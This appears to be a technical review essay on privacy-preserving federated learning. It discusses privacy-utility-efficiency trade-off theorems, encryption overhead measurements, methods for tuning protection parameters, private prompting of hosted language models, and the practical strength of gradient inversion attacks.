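In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect excellent privacy, utility and efficiency together "in certain scenarios". These scenarios must satisfy both assumptions: most protected models are clearly worse than the best, and protected messages are usually less efficient. The group itself says that encryption and secret sharing do not satisfy the assumption about models. This leaves noise and compression, and compression has the difficulty just described.

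For Gaussian noise, the September paper adds a minimum efficiency reduction of (ΞΓ/100) · min{1, s} to the bounds on leakage and utility loss discussed earlier. Its comparison table misprints the utility bound as twice what the proof supports. Adding noise to a 32-bit number normally produces another 32-bit number, so the amount of data sent need not change. It could rise if clients compress their messages, because random noise is hard to compress.

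The three-way theorem therefore does not cover encryption or secret sharing, the two methods for which an efficiency cost is easiest to demonstrate.

### Privacy with fewer bits

Chen, Kairouz and Özgür (2020), in *Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Trilemma*, had already proved that privacy and low communication are compatible. In their main setting, each of n clients holds a vector of d numbers with length at most 1, and a server estimates the average vector. Each client must satisfy local differential privacy with parameter ε and may send only b bits. The smallest achievable worst-case squared error is, up to a constant factor,

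d / (n · min(ε², ε, b)).

The result holds when the minimum is much smaller than d and n times the minimum exceeds d. Only the tighter of the two constraints affects the error. For example, with 100,000 clients, 1,000 numbers per vector and ε = 4, the formula gives 0.01 if each client sends one bit and 0.0025 if each sends four. Sending the entire vector would still give 0.0025.

To achieve this, a client first rewrites its vector so that the information is spread evenly over a slightly longer list of numbers, which reduces the error caused by rounding and noise. It then randomly rounds each number to one of two values, selects a few of the resulting bits, and randomly alters them before sending them. Applying the best privacy method and then the best compression method separately can produce an error that grows with d² instead of d. The scheme also requires the client and server to share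 random numbers, so that the server knows which entries the client selected. Otherwise the client must also send the position of each selected entry, which takes about 10 bits in this example.

This result does not contradict the three-way theorem. Stronger privacy still reduces accuracy, and in the example, lowering ε from 4 to 1 quadruples the error. But the protected messages are much smaller than the original vectors, so they violate Assumption 4.2. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper but say their own work differs because it is about federated learning and measures utility by model performance. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues point out that the error in averaging gradients determines how fast distributed training converges.

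### Measured costs of encryption and secure aggregation

Recent measurements of encryption overhead vary widely with the scheme and the hardware. In *FedHENet* (2026), which needs only one round of training, encryption made messages 2.25 times larger and added less than 5% to computing time when 10 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025), designed for networks of small devices, expanded an update of 65,536 numbers from 0.5 MB to 6.3 MB, about 12 times its original size. The September paper's efficiency bound, as published, could account for at most 0.5 MB of that 5.8 MB increase.

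Encryption can also take up much of a client's time. *FedBit* (2025) found that it took 51.9% of a client's round on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary processor, but only 4.5% with dedicated hardware. In other systems, the extra work falls mainly on the server. *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning* (2026) reports that encrypting about 2,000 parameters lengthened the median training time of a conventional image network from 205 to 240 minutes, and attributes most of the increase to the server. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods that combine cryptography with differential privacy, found that aggregating the clients' updates took up to 95% of total running time in its experiments.

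A designer can also move work between the clients and the server. In a hybrid scheme, clients use a cipher that needs less computation, and the server converts the result into a form it can add up. *Federated Learning* (2025) found that this reduced a client's encryption time from 3.2 to 0.3 seconds but increased the server's aggregation time from 0.09 to 0.22 seconds. Uploads became more than 2,000 times smaller, but total communication only halved.

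*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula et al., 2026) compared encryption with noise on Swedish health records. The researchers divided the records of about 660,000 people among four simulated county clients and predicted who would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. Encrypted training performed about as well as training on the pooled data, but took more computation and communication. Adding noise took less computation than encryption but reduced performance, more so for logistic regression than for a small neural network. These models had only 11 and 66 parameters, so the results are limited evidence of how much computation and communication a large network would need under encryption.

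Encryption and noise also protect against different attacks. Rajabi and Toorani state that their method does not stop anyone from inferring private data from the finished model. Differentially private noise can limit that leak, but it brings back the loss of accuracy that encryption avoids.

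## From theorem to choosing protection settings, 2023 to 2026

The 2022 theorems do not specify how much noise a hospital should add to its gradients. In 2023 Yang's group published two ways to decide: training the model many times with different settings and keeping the best results, or calculating the setting from a formula.

### Searching for good settings

In *Optimizing Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency in Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2023) proposed a search for settings that balance these three goals. Each candidate is a list of settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of noise. A full run of federated training with those settings gives the candidate's test error, privacy leakage and the resources used in training.

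One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose setting A gives a test error of 12% and a leakage of 0.7, B gives 15% and 0.4, and C gives 16% and 0.5. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. The results of the candidates that no other dominates form the Pareto front. When Kang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, leakage along the front rose noticeably as test error fell. They concluded that suitable noise settings are hard to find for uses such as healthcare, where privacy and accuracy both matter.

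Kang and colleagues adapted two existing search algorithms. NSGA-II imitates evolution by mixing and randomly altering 20 candidates to produce new ones, training a model with each, and keeping the 20 best for the next generation. Pareto set learning fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the results of 1,000 new candidates, and trains only with the most promising. They added a penalty to both algorithms for candidates that exceed a preset limit. With a leakage limit of 0.8 and a penalty factor of 20, a candidate with a leakage of 0.85 counts as 0.85 + 20 × 0.05, or 1.85, so the algorithms rarely keep it.

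The experiments simulated five clients with similar data, on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten rounds of training per candidate. They tested Gaussian noise, sparsification (withholding part of the model) and BatchCrypt, which speeds up homomorphic encryption by encrypting parameters in batches. The baselines were the same two algorithms without the penalty. Kang and colleagues scored each front by its hypervolume, the size of the region of worse outcomes that it dominates, averaged over three runs. The versions with the penalty scored higher throughout the 20 generations, for all three protections and on both datasets. In a smaller test on Fashion-MNIST, with 105 training runs instead of 420, Pareto set learning improved faster than NSGA-II and ended with equal or better results.

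These results show that a search wastes fewer runs when it takes the limits into account. They do not show that the chosen settings protect anyone's data, because Kang and colleagues ran no attack. They defined leakage as one minus the distortion, which for Gaussian noise they estimated as

ε_p = 1 − min{1, (σ²/c²) · √d}.

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, c is a cap on the size of what the client sends, and d is the number of parameters. The Fashion-MNIST network has about 269,000 parameters, so with c = 1 the formula gives zero leakage once σ reaches 0.044. The search allowed σ up to 1.

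Kang and colleagues justified the definition as a lower bound on Bayesian leakage, citing the 2022 theorem. But without distortion, the theorem's bound is C1, the leakage of an unprotected system, while their definition always gives 1.

With BatchCrypt, training time rose steeply as test error approached its minimum. Kang and colleagues judged the method unsuitable for uses such as advertising, where both accuracy and speed are essential. But this search also varied the number of neurons, and larger networks are usually more accurate but take longer to train and encrypt. Part of the extra time may therefore come from the larger model rather than the protection.

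### Calculating the setting from a bound

Such a search takes a lot of computing, and each trial run can leak more data. For both reasons, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2023) calculated the setting instead in *A Meta-learning Framework for Tuning Parameters of Protection Mechanisms*. Given a leakage budget ε, they look for the protection that meets it with the smallest weighted sum of utility loss and efficiency reduction. They assume that both losses grow with the strength of protection, so the answer is the weakest protection that meets the budget, whatever the weights.

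To check whether a setting meets the budget, they need an upper bound on leakage, which the 2022 theorems did not provide. The triangle inequality supplies one:

ε_p ≤ C1 + C2 · TV,

where C2 is ½(e^(2ξ) − 1), as before. This bound rises with distortion, so it cannot show that more protection helps. Zhang and colleagues replace it with one that falls:

ε_p ≤ 2C1 − C2 · TV.

They state that this holds whenever C2 · TV is at most C1. But the second bound follows from the first only when C2 · TV is at most half of C1, so the proof covers half the stated range. Within that half, the bound never drops below 1.5 × C1. A client that applies no protection leaks only C1, so the method cannot show that any setting reduces leakage.

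Setting the second bound equal to the budget gives the required distortion, (2C1 − ε)/C2. For Gaussian noise, this leads to a variance of

σ² = 100 · (2C1 − ε) / (C2 · √(Σ 1/σ_i⁴)).

In the earlier example, C1 was 0.3, ξ was 1, and the model had 100 parameters, each with a variance of 1. With these values, the formula works only for budgets between about 0.57 and 0.6. For a budget of 0.58, it gives a noise variance of 0.063. The client would add this noise, and make its model less accurate, to keep leakage below 0.58, although leakage without noise is 0.3.

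The settings for the other mechanisms are no more useful. With the same budget, a client using compression would keep each of the 100 entries with probability 0.99994, so it would send its complete update 99.4% of the time. The formula for Paillier encryption is missing a "1 −", but either way the public number n is close to √(2δ), where δ is the small width given to each unencrypted number. If δ is 0.5, n is about 1, whereas a secure key needs an n of about 2,048 bits.

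Zhang and colleagues use an attack to estimate C1 and ξ. They train several models from random starting points, run gradient inversion repeatedly on a small batch of images, and count how often it recovers each image closely enough. If the attack recovers a particular image in a batch of four in 60 of 100 attempts, they put the attacker's belief in that image at 60/400, or 0.15. Comparing these beliefs with the prior gives C1 and ξ.

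If the attack never recovers one of the images, the estimated belief for that image is zero, which makes ξ and C2 infinite. The paper's analysis of estimation error avoids this problem by assuming that C2 is known. A success rate also differs from a belief, because a real attacker has no original to check a reconstruction against. The 2023 preprint reports no experiments, so it contains no measurements of leakage or comparisons with other methods.

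### Later theory from the group

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Probably Approximately Correct Federated Learning*, tried to express privacy, utility and efficiency in one unit, the number of training examples. Probably approximately correct learning theory is about how many examples a learner needs to reach a small error with high probability. Their upper bounds on leakage and utility loss both shrink as the training set grows. They measure the attacker's effort as the number of reconstructed examples needed to train a good classifier. They also acknowledged that distortion, the measure used in the 2022 approach, describes the protection but not the attack, and that it depends on data distributions that are usually unknown in practice.

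Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Towards Achieving Near-optimal Utility for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, asked when a client can meet a privacy limit with almost no loss of utility. They assume the model's error is at most a constant times the squared distance between its parameters and the best ones. They also assume the parameters have limited size and are on average within a fixed distance of the best. The utility loss is then at most a constant times the distortion, minus a term for the variance of the protected parameters. They state that a client can bring this bound to zero by changing how often it samples each record.

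As printed, however, the definition of utility loss has the wrong sign. It takes the unprotected model's squared distance from the best parameters and subtracts the protected model's. If these squared distances are 1 and 4, the utility loss is −3, although protection made the model worse. An upper bound on this quantity limits how much protection can improve the model, but not how much it can worsen it.

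The 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues on Bayesian and local differential privacy, which Yang did not coauthor, also appeared as *Bridging Privacy and Robustness for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Privacy and robustness are related because local differential privacy requires similar output distributions for any two datasets. It therefore limits how far someone can shift a client's output by corrupting its records. It also limits the influence of honest records, which reduces accuracy.

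In *Deciphering the Interplay between Attack and Protection Complexity in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues, including Yang (2025), compare the effort an attack takes with how much protection changes the parameters. They define protection complexity as the expected squared distance between the original and protected parameters. For example, adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to each of 100 parameters gives a protection complexity of 1. Attack complexity is the smallest number of iterations after which the attacker's average error falls to a chosen threshold.

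This average includes the early iterations, so it can make an attack look harder than it is. If the error is 1 for the first 100 iterations and zero after that, the average takes 1,000 iterations to fall to 0.1, although the attacker has the data after 101. The paper does improve on the 2022 proof by assuming an attacker who knows how the client generates its noise.

Other papers propose learning the distortion during training. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2024), in *A Unified Learn-to-Distort-Data Framework*, distort the training data instead of the parameters. Their lower bound on utility loss keeps the 2022 assumption that most protected models are clearly worse than the best.

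Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust the distortion of each parameter separately in *Theoretically Principled Federated Learning for Balancing Privacy and Utility*, a revision of a 2023 paper with Yang. The client keeps the overall distortion within set limits while reducing its effect on performance. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST, the resulting models outperformed the baselines at the same privacy budgets.

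In these experiments, though, the budget only sets the size of the distortion, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim formal differential privacy for the method. Differential privacy depends on noise from a known distribution, but here the client chooses the distortion by optimising on its own data, so the distortion could reveal something about that data. The method therefore falls short of the provable guarantees that the group called for in 2022.

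### Prompts sent to a hosted language model

The group also extended its theorem from training to the use of a trained model. In *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024) consider a user who sends prompts to a language model on a company's server. The server is again the semi-honest adversary.

To protect a prompt, the user's software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. It adds random noise to each embedding and converts the result back into a token with a similar meaning. The server receives only the altered prompt. It could try to recover the original by hiding each token in turn and using the language model BERT to predict it, by looking for the token with the closest embedding, or by prompting a model such as GPT-4 to reconstruct the text.

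The theorem states that a weighted sum of privacy leakage and utility loss is at least a positive constant that depends on the problem. Leakage means how well the server can infer the original prompt from the altered one. Zhang and colleagues exclude encryption and secure multi-party computation because both need the server's cooperation, and the server offers only an interface to its model. A user of such a service therefore has fewer ways to avoid the trade-off than a hospital in federated training, which can encrypt its gradients without losing accuracy.

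The paper's illustration suggests a way to avoid part of the trade-off. One prompt mentions a man's name, address and high blood pressure, and a second leaves out the sensitive details. If the answer does not depend on his name or address, omitting them does not make it worse. The trade-off matters for private facts that the answer depends on. Even then, the user can recover some of the lost quality with InferDPT, a method the paper describes. A model under the user's control writes the final answer using the original prompt and the server's reply to the altered prompt.

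Yang also coauthored *FATE-LLM* (2023), which presents a framework that lets companies fine-tune a language model together while training only a small share of its parameters.

### Does gradient inversion work in practice?

The case for protecting gradients depends on how much an attacker can recover from them in a working system. Baochun Li's group at the University of Toronto doubts that attackers can recover much. In *More than Enough is Too Much* (2023), Wang, Hugh and Li tested existing attacks after removing several assumptions they considered impractical, and found only a limited threat to raw data. The attacks worked better early in training and when the model's initial weights had a narrow distribution. They proposed a defence that adds noise according to the current risk and reduces the noise as training goes on.

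Du, Hu and colleagues similarly found in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (2025) that the attacks work poorly under practical local training and that simple processing of the gradients can stop them. However, Dimitrov and colleagues showed in *SPEAR* (2024) that a server that follows the protocol can exactly recover whole batches of up to about 25 ImageNet photographs. Their method relies on the structure of gradients in fully connected networks, so it does not show that every architecture is equally exposed.

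If the risk changes during training, C1, the leakage without protection, changes too. The group's estimate of C1 would then depend on how long its test models had trained. One fixed noise setting could also be too weak in early rounds and stronger than necessary in later ones.

### Trusted hardware

Google researchers have proposed using a different form of protection, the trusted execution environment. This is an isolated part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read and that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Daly, Eichner and colleagues suggest defining federated learning by privacy principles, such as using no more data than necessary and letting outsiders verify how a system handles it. Under this definition, a phone could send encrypted data to a server if only an approved program inside the protected hardware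 could decrypt it.

The March 2022 paper excluded secure hardware from its analysis. Like homomorphic encryption, such hardware can hide individual contributions from the operator without making the model less accurate. A program running on it can also add noise once to the combined result, which requires less noise for the same level of differential privacy than having every client add its own. But clients must trust the manufacturer and the hardware's defences against physical attacks and indirect leaks, such as those through the timing of computations.
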